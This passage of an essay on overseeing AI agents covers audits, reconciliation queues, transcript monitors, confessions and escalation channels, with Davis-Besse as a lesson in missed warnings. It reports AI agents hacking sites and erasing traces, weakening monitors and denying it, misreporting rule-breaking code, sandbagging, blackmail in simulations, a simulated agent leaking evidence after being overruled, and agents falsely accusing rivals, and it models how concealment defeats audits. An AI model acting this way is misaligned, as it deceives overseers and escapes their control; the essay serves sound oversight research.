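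Majid and colleagues found that agents had entered some non-public test versions of websites. But some of the agents' techniques had erased records or made them inaccessible, so public information alone could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data. Asymmetric could not tell whether the agents had covered their tracks deliberately, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*. OpenAI replied that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research.

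The surviving public traces could look the same whether or not the agents took anything sensitive, so this is not evidence that they did. The missing information probably exists elsewhere. Majid told the Financial Times that OpenAI holds the main records of its agents' reasoning and that the affected organisations hold some records too, according to Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*. Someone with both sets of records could compare what an agent tried to do with what each website sent back, but Asymmetric had no right to either set.

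### Invitation or subpoena

METR calls its investigation an excellent precedent, and there is a good case for that. OpenAI let outside investigators read more than a thousand transcripts during its own inquiry, raised their limit on AI use tenfold, and twice invited them back to deal with gaps in the data. Without this access, the investigators would have been in much the same position as Asymmetric. The published report differs from OpenAI's on important points and describes its own weaknesses at length.

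But every improvement depended on OpenAI's consent. On August 3 the investigators asked for broader data and offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue without it, saying the full data would take much longer to assemble. It offered the larger set only after the tracing test showed how much was missing. If OpenAI had refused, the public report would have been based on about 30% of the relevant activity.

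A company with more to hide might not invite anyone to investigate. Reuters, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reported that some people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted widening an inquiry into a related incident. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. Willison doubts that a cover-up would make sense, because so much of the evidence was already on public websites.

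In September 2026 Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in The Guardian for a federal agency to investigate serious AI incidents, a proposal summarised in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. The agency could compel documents and testimony, as the NTSB can after an air accident, and bring in outside experts such as METR. The law would protect developers by defining what triggers an investigation, limiting it to the incident, shielding some confidential information and giving one agency priority over others. Arnold and Llerena say that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise. As far as they know, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's permission.

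Such an agency could have questioned the staff who decided on June 27 to let the test continue, and demanded the storage OpenAI preserved from before July 6. It could not have recovered action times that nobody had recorded. It would also need specialists and a large computing budget, and employees might speak less freely to an official with a subpoena than nine of them did to invited researchers. The agency would have to be designed carefully for these reasons, but the objection remains that voluntary investigations are least likely where a company has the most to lose. An embedded evaluator already has access like an employee's and can start sooner, but still needs the company's consent.

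### How rare audits can deter an agent

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, ask when the prospect of a random audit would stop an agent from breaking the rules, before there is any damage to investigate. The two economists start from an old result about crime: people obey a rule if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, outweighs what they would gain by breaking it. A heavier penalty therefore makes up for rarer inspections.

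Suppose an agent gains 10 points by cheating. An audit of a run in which it cheated has a 0.5 chance of finding the evidence, and the penalty is 1,000 points. The share of runs that the developer has to audit is:

gain ÷ chance of finding evidence ÷ penalty = 10 ÷ 0.5 ÷ 1,000 = 2%

At that rate, the expected penalty is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 points, which cancels the gain. At any higher rate, cheating loses points on average. With people, this approach soon reaches a limit because nobody can pay a fine larger than what they own. But the developer of an AI agent sets the training scores, so it can raise the penalty to 2,000 points and audit only 1% of runs.

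The calculation changes if the agent can hide what it did. The table adds some invented ways of doing so to the same example.

| What the agent can do | Cost to the agent | Gain after that cost | Chance that an audit finds evidence | Audit rate that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide nothing | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Hide most of the evidence | 2 | 8 | 0.05 | 16% |
| Erase all the evidence cheaply | 1 | 9 | 0 | None |
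| Erase all the evidence at great cost | 12 | −2 | 0 | 2%, because erasing doesn't pay |

When the agent can easily erase the evidence, the formula divides by zero. The developer could audit every run and set the penalty at a million points, but the audits would find nothing and the agent would still come out 9 points ahead. The result can change only if the evidence becomes harder to erase or the agent gains less from cheating. This is a strong argument for keeping a record with another organisation, because the agent would have to break into a second system to erase it.

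More auditing can also make cheating harder to see. One example is the agent that can give up 2 points to hide most of the evidence. If the developer audits 0.4% of runs, hiding would lose the agent more points than it saves, and audits catch one cheating run in 500. If the developer audits 1%, hiding saves more points than it loses, and audits catch only one in 2,000. A manager who looked only at the number of cases caught might conclude that the agent had improved.

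Rare audits also fail if the agent can find out beforehand which runs the developer will audit. An agent that could learn this by giving up 1 point would cheat only in the unaudited runs, so no penalty would deter it. In this example, the developer would have to audit 90% of runs before the information was no longer worth the point.

### What failed in July

Gans and Holden blame the size of the penalty and the timing of the check in the Hugging Face case, both of which OpenAI controlled. They do not fault the evidence, because the record of the main violation survived.

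The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which meant losing only the credit for the task. An agent that stopped working on an impossible task would earn no credit anyway, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat. Agents that thought they had already disqualified themselves had even less reason to hold back. This fits OpenAI's finding that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 22% of tasks that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI had also fixed the scoring method in advance, so anything the agents learned about it would stay useful. Choosing among several methods at random after each run would have made that knowledge less useful.

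Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* notes that these conclusions come from a mathematical model, not an experiment. The model assumes that agents weigh gains against penalties correctly. A real agent's behaviour depends on what its training reinforced, and Gans and Holden accept that a larger penalty on paper may not change what it does.

One proposed remedy is to give an agent credit for stopping. Suppose an agent gets 6 points for reporting that it can't solve a task and 10 for a correct flag. An attempt to cheat with a 50% chance of success is then worth 5 points on average, so the agent does better to stop. But an honest agent would also stop whenever it put its chance of solving a task below 60%, including on hard tasks it could have solved.

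## Finding and resolving contradictions between accounts

A random audit examines a small share of runs, most of which are probably in order. A contradiction queue contains only cases where two accounts disagree, and an independent reviewer must explain each disagreement before closing the case. Accountants and nuclear plants have used similar procedures for decades. At one plant in Ohio, the procedure failed even though workers had reported the right problem.

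### Bank statements and condition reports

A company's bookkeeper and its bank both record its payments, and at the end of the month someone compares the two records. Suppose the books show a balance of $10,000 and the bank statement shows $10,700. A supplier has not yet cashed a $500 cheque, which explains most of the difference. The other $200 goes on a list of unexplained items. The bookkeeper may have missed a customer's payment or entered a bill twice, and the $200 stays on the list until someone finds the cause.

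Comparing the books with the bank statement works because the bank writes the statement without the bookkeeper's help. The person who compares them should also not handle the money, or a dishonest bookkeeper could invent an explanation for any mismatch.

American nuclear plants use a broader procedure, the corrective action programme, which federal rules require. Anyone who works at a plant can file a *condition report* about anything that is not as it should be, such as a leaking valve or a skipped step in a procedure. Chesnutt (2014), in *Follow-up Discussion Regarding Trends in ISFSI Dose Rates*, an email to the regulator, attached the version that the power company Xcel Energy used:

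1. A worker files a report, even after fixing the problem, because the company also uses reports to look for trends. If the problem might affect safety, the worker tells the shift manager immediately.
2. Staff grade the report's severity and calculate a priority from 1 to 100.
3. A named manager becomes responsible for the report, and a named person carries out each task by a due date.
4. The manager approves the finished work. If the problem comes back, staff file one report about the problem and another about the failed fix.

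Some reports start from a routine comparison. At Xcel's Prairie Island plant, an engineer reviews radiation readings from the spent-fuel casks every quarter and must file a report if they are rising.

Xcel's procedure also has a label for abnormal conditions that nobody can explain, and gives rust on air filters at Davis-Besse as an example.

### Rust at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant on Lake Erie. The cooling water in its reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The reactor vessel's steel lid, called the head, was 6.63 inches thick and had 69 nozzles passing through it. If a nozzle cracks, water escapes and evaporates, leaving boric acid on the head. Wet boric acid can corrode this kind of steel quickly, leaving red or brown deposits.

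On March 5, 2002, a cracked nozzle tipped to one side while workers were repairing it. Beside it they found a cavity that went all the way through the steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed to hold back the cooling water, had kept the water in.

Staff had filed several reports about the deposits and the rust. The table draws on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* and the operator's *Root Cause Analysis Report*.

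| Report | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Rust-coloured deposits on the head, of which engineers could inspect only 50% to 60% | Closed after nearly three years, partly on the assumption that dry boric acid would not corrode the hot steel |
| 1999 | Iron oxide (rust) on the filters of radiation monitors | Staff installed extra air filters but never established where the rust came from |
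| 2000, no. 0782 | Heavy red and brown deposits, with a recommendation for a detailed inspection | Attributed to leaking flanges above the head, with no check for corrosion |
| 2000, no. 1037 | Boric acid on the head and its insulation | Closed with a statement that cleaning had removed the deposits and an inspection had found no damage |

The statement used to close report 1037 was wrong. A video shows deposits still on the head after the cleaning, and the NRC team found no evidence that anyone inspected the centre of the head afterwards. A reviewer had earlier noted that report 1037 would deal with the effects on the head and report 0782 with the leaking flanges, but neither response evaluated the deposits left on the head. The plant had graded both reports "routine", and supervisors signed off on an answer that did not address the problem.

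Meanwhile, staff kept treating the symptoms. They cleaned boric acid off the air coolers 28 times between November 1998 and February 2002, and the engineer in charge requested each new cleaning as soon as the last was finished. Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month but at times needed changing every day. According to the *Root Cause Analysis Report*, managers might have suspected the head if someone had reviewed these signs together, but nobody did.

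The plant's quality auditors praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the head. They relied on the condition report and had not looked at the head or watched the videos. In one video, the people inspecting the head can be heard talking about "mountains" of boron. The plant therefore had two contradictory accounts of the same head, and no procedure required anyone to compare them.

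Staff also had reasons not to look closely. Managers wanted to restart the reactor on schedule, and the cleaning equipment was gone after one day. The number of engineers had fallen from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001. The plant often assigned a problem to whoever reported it, so some overworked engineers did not report problems.

### What the company told the regulator

In August 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked plants like Davis-Besse to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a shutdown planned for the spring. It sent the NRC five letters arguing that its past inspections were good enough. The NRC had started preparing an order to close the plant but let it run until mid-February.

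According to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. Federal juries later convicted two former employees, a manager (Justice Department, *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Convicted for Concealing Information*) and an engineer (Justice Department, *Former FENOC Employee Convicted for Concealing Information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2008), of concealing information and making false statements. The NRC (2006) had also fined the company $5.45 million, the largest fine in the agency's history.

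Prosecutors alleged that the company claimed to have inspected parts of the head that its engineers could not inspect. In a 1996 report, plant staff had estimated that 50% to 60% of the head was accessible, so an official who compared that report with the letters might have noticed the contradiction. But the NRC had missed other warnings too. Its senior inspector at the plant learned of the deposits in spring 2000 and neither investigated nor told a supervisor. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found that the NRC had underestimated the risk of letting the plant run, and that even this low estimate exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted.

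### Who may close a case

The reports at Davis-Besse reached the right people, who closed them with plausible explanations that nobody had checked. Whoever closes a case should therefore have nothing to gain from closing it, which rules out anyone responsible for the schedule or the equipment. But independence is not enough, since the quality auditors did not work for the engineers and still repeated their mistake. The reviewer also has to check the explanation against evidence other than the report. The assumption about dry boric acid should have failed this check, because the rust was evidence against it.

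A reviewer who closes a case because another case covers the same question should check that the other case does cover it. Otherwise, the question can go unaddressed in both files, as happened with the corrosion in reports 0782 and 1037.

Davis-Besse now has more checks. A team of managers from several departments reviews how staff have graded each report, and a review board examines the finished work. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2025) rated the programme generally effective, but NRC inspectors found a mistake. In April 2024 the calculated flow of cooling water had exceeded a limit meant to stop the fuel assemblies from lifting. Staff suspected that temperature readings had drifted and decided that no further evaluation was needed. They didn't notice that drifting readings could also make another safety calculation wrong until the inspectors pointed it out a year later.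 The inspectors rated the safety significance as very low.

The NRC makes such checks regularly under its *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2023). Inspectors look for trends in a plant's reports twice a year and examine four to eight problems in depth. Every two years a team spends about 250 hours on the programme. The procedure suggests looking at backlogs and at decisions to accept a defect as it is. It also warns that a department that reports few problems of its own may be setting its threshold for reporting too high.

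### Agents whose reports contradict their work

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested how AI agents report on work that breaks the rules. They gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass all five. The agents were told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but also that the task would be accepted only if every test passed.

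In 467 of 840 runs, the agent broke the rules to pass the faulty test. In 101 of those runs (22%), it stated or implied in its report that the code followed the specification. In another 142, it explained the conflict clearly, and in the rest it was vague or didn't mention the conflict. Gemini 3.6 Flash misdescribed its code in 53% of its rule-breaking runs, and Kimi K3 in none. Two Claude models never broke the rules.

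These figures do not apply to ordinary work, because Ozer and Nti had made the tasks impossible to complete honestly. In 280 further runs, they told the agents that the specification took priority and that reporting the conflict was acceptable, and none of the agents broke the rules. Two AI models judged the reports, and the researchers planned that part of the analysis only after reading the transcripts.

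The experiment also shows why it matters which accounts are compared. Some agents truthfully reported that all tests had passed, so a queue that compared this claim with the test results would find no contradiction. To find one, it would have to compare the code with the specification, for example by running tests the agents had never seen.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents, while doing ordinary engineering tasks, had weakened the systems that monitor for AI misbehaviour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. When a user asked one agent whether it had removed a monitor, the agent denied it. OpenAI does not yet have a satisfying explanation for the behaviour. It gave neither case its highest severity grade, the only one that alerts its security team immediately.

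### A queue for an AI system

The operator first has to decide which accounts to compare. The online shop from the earlier example has four:

| Account | Who controls it | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | The agent | What the agent told the customer | It may be false |
| The tool log | The shop | What the agent instructed the payment system to do | It omits actions that bypass the gateway |
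| The payment company's record | The payment company | How much money moved | It does not show what anyone intended |
| The customer's complaint | The customer | What the customer received and expected | Customers rarely complain about errors in their favour |

Comparing the agent's report with the tool log can reveal a false report, and comparing the tool log with the payment company's record can reveal a refund that bypassed the log. A complaint may be the only sign of an error that all the records share.

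The *matching rule* defines when two accounts disagree. The shop's rule could require the order number and amount to be identical in the agent's report, the tool log and the payment record, and all three to exist within 24 hours of the refund. A missing entry would then open a case, just as a wrong amount would. The software should then save copies of all the accounts in an append-only log, so that nobody can resolve the mismatch by editing one of them.

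Free text is much harder to match than figures. Ozer and Nti searched their reports for keywords and found 95 that disclosed the conflict, whereas the AI judges found 259 that disclosed it at least partly. Many of the reports used vague terms such as "calibration expectation". An operator can avoid some of this difficulty by making the agent enter the order number, amount and outcome in separate fields. The software should also compare those fields with the message to the customer, because an agent could enter $400 and still write "$40 refunded".

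On the day a case opens, nobody knows its cause, so its severity should reflect the worst plausible explanation. At Davis-Besse, staff assumed the most harmless one, a leaking flange, and graded the report accordingly. The shop could use grades like these:

| Grade | Example | First response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | An agent denies having switched off a safety control | Within an hour, with the agent suspended | 2 days |
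| Medium | The amounts differ by $100 or more | Next working day | 5 working days |
| Low | The amounts differ by less than $100 | Within a week | 30 days |

A case that is still unexplained at its deadline should move up a grade, and so should a group of minor cases that involve the same tool or the same agent version. Under this rule, senior managers would eventually have heard about the repeated cleaning of the air coolers.

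Each case also needs an owner, a named manager responsible for getting it investigated and the fault corrected. The owner should not automatically be the person who found the mismatch, or staff will learn not to look for mismatches. In Xcel's programme, the responsible manager also approved the finished work and decided whether to allow more time. For an AI system, it would be safer for the independent reviewer to make both decisions, as well as any decision to lower the grade.

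To close a case, the reviewer should write down which account was wrong, what evidence from a third source confirms this, and whether the same fault has affected other runs. If nobody can find the cause, the reviewer should record that and keep the case open. The agent involved should never close the case, but other software could use a fixed rule to close harmless differences, such as a payment record that arrives a day late, as long as a person checks a sample of them.

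Finally, the operator should regularly publish the number of open cases in each grade and the age of the oldest. Age matters because 40 open cases are a very different problem when the oldest is nine days old than when it is nearly three years old, like the 1996 report at Davis-Besse. Publishing these figures tempts the operator to close cases too early or compare fewer records. It should therefore also publish how many closed cases an outsider later reopened and how many comparisons it made, since having no open cases is reassuring only if the operator has made enough comparisons to find contradictions.

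### The refund case from start to finish

Suppose the shop has this queue on the day its agent refunds $400 for a $40 kettle:

1. On Monday afternoon, the agent pays $400 and reports "$40 refunded".
2. That night, the software finds $40 in the agent's report but $400 in the tool log, the payment record and the shop's order database. It opens a medium case and saves copies of all four.
3. On Tuesday, the payments manager becomes the owner. An engineer finds that the agent proposed the wrong amount, then searches for other refunds larger than the price of the item and finds six.
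4. On Thursday, the engineer adds a rule that blocks any refund above the purchase price.
5. On Friday, a reviewer from internal audit checks all seven refunds with the payment company, tries to make an excessive refund to test the block, and closes the case.

Three weeks later, another manager changes the amount in the order database to $40. That night's comparison finds $40 in the database and $400 in the payment record, and opens a new case. The order number links the new case to the earlier one, which includes a saved copy of the database entry showing $400, so the reviewer can see at once that someone has changed the database.

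If the shop had relied on complaints, it might never have found the mistake, because the customer had received $360 too much. A customer who was refunded only $4 would probably have complained quickly.

### How many alerts a reviewer has to read

Software can compare refund amounts with very few false alarms. Many other contradictions have to be found in long transcripts, such as when an agent claims to have checked a file it never opened. People cannot read millions of transcripts, so operators use AI models to pick out the suspicious ones.

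In October 2026, Hall and Thompson tested how well this works. They used METR's MALT collection, in which people had labelled agents' transcripts for misbehaviour, and asked five AI models to find the same cases. Two of the models were from METR's original test and three were newer, including GPT-6 Astra. Hall and Thompson added a second set of transcripts, of risky actions by agents working for real users.

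A reviewing model can be set to flag more or fewer transcripts. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all the *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats on a task to get a better score, and about 80% of the *sandbagging*, in which an agent deliberately hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging was artificial. The testers had typically told a model to sabotage its task and then removed those instructions from its written reasoning, so real cases may be easier or harder to spot. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts.

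A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but false alarms can greatly outnumber real cases when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose an operator has a million runs a month and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, end in a false report. A reviewing model catches 98% of the false reports and wrongly flags 1% of the honest runs:

- False reports caught: 1,000 × 0.98 = 980
- Honest runs flagged: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
- Share of alerts that are real: 980 ÷ (980 + 9,990) = 8.9%, or about one in eleven

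The next table shows how the result depends on the reviewing model, assuming a person needs ten minutes to check an alert and works 160 hours a month.

| False reports caught | Honest runs flagged | Alerts a month | Share that are real | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1% | 10,970 | 1 in 11 | 11 |
| 80% | 5% | 50,750 | 1 in 63 | 53 |
| 98% | 0.1% | 1,979 | 1 in 2 | 2 |

Reducing false alarms therefore helps far more than catching the last few false reports. People who find nothing wrong in ten of every eleven alerts are also likely to read the remaining one less carefully.

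Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are not yet suitable where an operator must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An operator can make such an estimate by correcting the share of runs flagged for the known error rates:

(share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (1.097% − 1%) ÷ (98% − 1%) = 0.1%

This gives the right answer in the example, but only because the false-alarm rate is known exactly. If that rate were 1.1%, the same number of alerts would be consistent with no false reports. The method is therefore much more reliable when misbehaviour is common than when it is rare.

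### Fewer cases, second reviewers and samples

Handling minor problems separately can reduce the workload. NEI's *Reduce Cumulative Impact from the Corrective Action Program*, a bulletin from the American nuclear industry's trade association, recommends this so that plants can concentrate on the most significant problems. This is reasonable, since a serious case is easy to miss among many trivial ones, but it depends on grading cases correctly, and Davis-Besse had graded its two reports from 2000 as routine. Minor cases should at least stay in the same database, where software can detect repetition.

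Another way is to have a second model check every alert before a person sees it. If the second model is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it confirms about 960 of the 980 real cases and only about 100 of the 9,990 false alarms. About 91% of the remaining alerts are then real, and a person can check them all in about 177 hours, slightly more than one month's work. However, the two models together miss about 40 false reports, compared with 20 for the first model alone.

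The improvement depends mostly on whether the two models make different mistakes. If the second model repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 remain and only one alert in six is real. Models may well share mistakes, because many trust a confident tone, and METR's investigators found that their AI readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model is biased when it audits another model from the same company. A second reviewer is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes if it comes from another supplier or checks the outside records without seeing the agent's explanation.

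Operators also need to check runs that raised no alert to learn what the reviewers miss. A random sample gives only a rough estimate. In the one-model example, 20 false reports are left among about 989,000 unflagged runs, so a person would have to read about 49,000 runs to expect to find one. If a sample of 1,000 contains no false reports, the operator can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean up to about 3,000 false reports a month. It therefore makes sense to check every run that could do serious harm, such as one that issues a large refund, and sample the rest.

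Sampling works much better for checking whether reviewers close cases properly. If they have wrongly closed 5% of cases, an outsider who re-examines 60 randomly chosen closed cases has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. The outsider has to choose the cases and go back to the original records. At Davis-Besse, someone who read only the closing notes would have wrongly concluded that the reactor vessel head was clean.

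## Channels through which an AI system can report problems

Comparing records cannot reveal a problem that only the agent has noticed. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight AI models programming problems with faulty tests. The models were free to mention the fault in every run. In 44.3% of 1,800 runs, the model's written reasoning or code comments mentioned something wrong with the tests, but only 11.8% of the submitted answers did.

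AI agents don't always report problems, likely in part because training usually rewards finished work, so an agent that admits it took a shortcut may score worse than one that says nothing. Researchers have tried to remove this penalty by asking for a separate report after the task, or by giving the agent a way to report a problem while it is still working.

### How confessions work

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report its own violations. After its normal answer, the model writes a second one, called a *confession*, which training scores only for honesty:

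1. The model does a task, and the usual graders score its answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and style.
2. A system message, which normally comes from the developer and not the user, asks for a confession.
3. The model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including unstated ones. It judges whether the answer followed each of them and describes any ambiguities or difficult decisions.
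4. A separate AI judge scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the judgements are accurate and the uncertainties are all there.
5. This score affects only the confession. The score for the answer stays the same, whatever the model admits.

A model that cheats and confesses therefore keeps the points it got by cheating and earns more for the confession. The immunity for pilots removes a similar reason for silence, but it covers only inadvertent violations, while a model can also confess to deliberate ones. Confessions don't discourage cheating, and OpenAI presents them only as a way to reveal bad behaviour.

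A model that can fool the usual graders might also fool the judge that scores its confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honest confessions would usually still score higher, because admitting to cheating is easier than denying it convincingly. The table is based on their example of a hard programming task, but the 90% rate at which the judge accepts true admissions is invented.

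| Output | Honest option | Dishonest option | Option with the higher average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | A real solution passes 10% of the time | A cheat passes 50% of the time | Cheating |
| Confession | The judge accepts an admission 90% of the time | The judge accepts a denial 50% of the time | Admitting it |

Any figure above 50% would give the same result. The model can show exactly how it cheated, so the judge has to check only that one claim instead of searching the whole answer for faults.

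The argument is weaker for subtle cheating. Suppose the judge accepts a denial 99.9% of the time, but accepts a true and complicated explanation only 95% of the time because it sometimes fails to follow the explanation. The model then scores better by not confessing. Confession training is therefore likely to work best for blatant cheating, which other methods are also most likely to find.

### What the confessions revealed

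OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the model must have failed to confess a larger share of its violations. If it had broken its instructions in 22% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess one violation in five.

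In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to alternate between sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge increasingly accepted this. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. This supports Barak and colleagues' argument, because the model could have exploited the judge in both outputs but did so only in the answer. However, a wrong word count is easy to confirm once pointed out, so the result may not extend to violations that are hard to explain.

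Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training generally made a model that had misbehaved more likely to admit failing to follow an instruction. The results got worse in a test of sandbagging, in which the instructions ruled out deployment if the model scored above 50%. The model often admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline. But the omission is serious for an investigator, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake when the motive is missing.

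Most of the missing confessions had a simpler cause, either ambiguous instructions or a model that didn't realise it had made a mistake. If the shop's refund agent typed the extra zero without noticing, it would report "$40 refunded" and then state in its confession that it had followed every instruction. Rewarding honesty wouldn't prevent this, so an operator that collects confessions also has to keep comparing records.

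A confession's fixed format also limits what it can reveal. Barak and colleagues note that a model may answer every question honestly and still not mention a problem developers never thought to ask about. Its written reasoning is more likely to reveal such a problem. In many of their tests, an AI monitor did worse with confessions than with written reasoning, though some of those tests measured the influence of a hint or a bias and were poorly suited to confessions. But confessions also worked when the model wrote no reasoning, which would make them valuable if future models stop reasoning in readable text.

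### Reporting a problem during the task

An *escalation channel* lets an agent report a problem while it can still choose what to do about it, whereas a confession comes after the harm has occurred. In an experiment published in 2025, Gomez added such a channel to a simulation in which AI models could blackmail a fictional company executive. Across ten models, the rate of harmful actions fell from 38.73% to 1.21%.

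The 2026 experiment used nine ordinary programming problems, each with tests that rejected some correct solutions or contained wrong data. An agent cheated if it wrote the expected answers directly into its program or edited the tests. In some runs, the agent had a tool for reporting faults to an independent authority. In others, it had a written policy that prohibited both kinds of cheating, or it had both the tool and the policy. The eight models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Moonshot, and each row of the table covers 360 runs.

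| What the agent had | Runs with cheating | Runs in which it reported a fault through the tool |
|---|---|---|
| No tool or policy | 23.6% | No tool |
| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% | No tool |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| The written policy | 9.7% | No tool |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% | 26.4% |

The policy reduced cheating more than the tool did, and the two together reduced it most. With both, six of the eight models never cheated, and two of Google's Gemini models accounted for all 19 remaining cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often with only the tool or only the policy than with neither. Agents given both the tool and the policy solved about as many problems as before (52.5% compared with 50.6%), so they weren't simply reporting faults to avoid the work.

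Of 154 reports, 153 identified the real fault in the tests. In 73 runs, a report identified a fault that an AI monitor had missed when reading the agent's reasoning and comments.

The experiment cannot separate the tool's effect from that of the instructions, which also told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests. Ozer and Nti's agents stopped breaking the rules after receiving clearer instructions alone. Gomez also left out six models that rarely cheated, so the 23.6% is probably higher than the rate for current models in general. The nine problems all came from one collection and provide little evidence of how agents would behave in other settings, such as a bank.

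Still, an operator can add a reporting tool and a one-page policy cheaply and without retraining the model. They could complement the proposal to change training so that agents get credit for stopping safely.

### Who receives the report

The simplest way for an AI system to report a problem is to raise it in the conversation. In its published guidance for Claude, Anthropic writes that the model can carry out a request while expressing disagreement or concern, and that refusing never violates its absolute prohibitions. The guidance gives Claude a strong duty not to deceive but only a weak duty to volunteer information, and an operator's business reasons can outweigh that weaker duty. An objection in a conversation also reaches only the person giving the instructions, who may be responsible for the problem.

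In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end persistently abusive conversations (Jackson, 2025, *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect ‘Model Welfare’*). However, ending a conversation does not report the problem to anyone who could investigate it.

The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that agents use a company's internal whistleblowing channel without notifying the user. Agents that do AI research inside a company can read its files and staff messages, and AI monitors can read the logs of people and other AI systems. Both may therefore find evidence of misconduct that no employee has seen. It is unclear whether current systems can investigate such evidence well, though the essay argues that developers could probably train them to.

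Outside researchers have also begun to offer hotlines for AI agents. Two opened in September 2026 after a series of incidents, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, built the AI Contact Hotline for agents in restricted environments, which may be able to open web pages but not send data in the usual way. The agent includes its message in the web address it requests. The other, AI Agent Hotline, is for agents with unrestricted internet access and lets them make a report public. Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien* describes both as ways to alert human researchers, and people can use them too.

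Those researchers are independent of the operator, but they have no authority to suspend its agents or demand its records. A hotline that accepts messages from restricted environments also creates a security problem for the operator, because an agent could use the same connection to send out confidential data.

### When the reviewer disagrees with the agent

An AI agent that reports a problem may not accept the answer it receives. In July 2026 Anthropic published a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, worked as an assistant at a fictional version of the company. Atlas found that a model due for release appeared to have failed a safety test. It told colleagues and then emailed a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to go ahead with the release.

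Atlas wrote back that it respected the decision. It then tried to alert outside researchers, and when that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee and helped her leak it, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026). Aengus Lynch, who led the research, considered this an example of AI out of control even if Atlas's motives were ethical, and asked who would be accountable for the leak. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, warned that researchers can construct such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. Atlas's instructions included "do the right thing, even when it's hard", which may have encouraged it to persist.

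The simulated chief executive was also a poor choice of reviewer because he was deciding whether to release the model, though Atlas might have rejected an independent reviewer's answer too. Operators need to decide in advance what an agent may do after someone overrules it. A sensible rule would let the agent record its objection and refuse to continue, but not contact anyone outside the approved channel.

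Users have already objected to agents that report people on their own initiative. In 2025, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman described how Claude Opus 4 behaved in tests with unusual instructions and unlimited access to tools. If it saw someone using faked data to market a drug, for example, it might try to report them by email. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* quotes a user who would never give the model access to their computer. The concern is reasonable, because an agent that sees only some of the files can easily misunderstand a legitimate activity.

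An operator could reduce the privacy risk by having the agent submit only a short description, a transcript number and the relevant step. A reviewer with permission to read the transcript would open it inside the operator's systems. The operator could still ignore reports, so each report should be stored in an append-only log with the reviewer's decision, and an outside party should keep a cryptographic hash of the log.

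### False reports and silence

The accuracy of the reports in Gomez's experiment is encouraging, but agents had the tool only on problems that really were faulty, so the experiment cannot show how often an agent would report a fault that doesn't exist. If few tasks have faulty tests, false reports could easily outnumber correct ones, as false alarms do when AI models review transcripts.

Agents may also have reasons to make false reports. Gomez cites experiments by Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt in which misaligned agents falsely accused competitors to get rid of them. A reviewer should treat an agent's report as a reason to check the records, and should never permanently suspend another agent based on that report alone.

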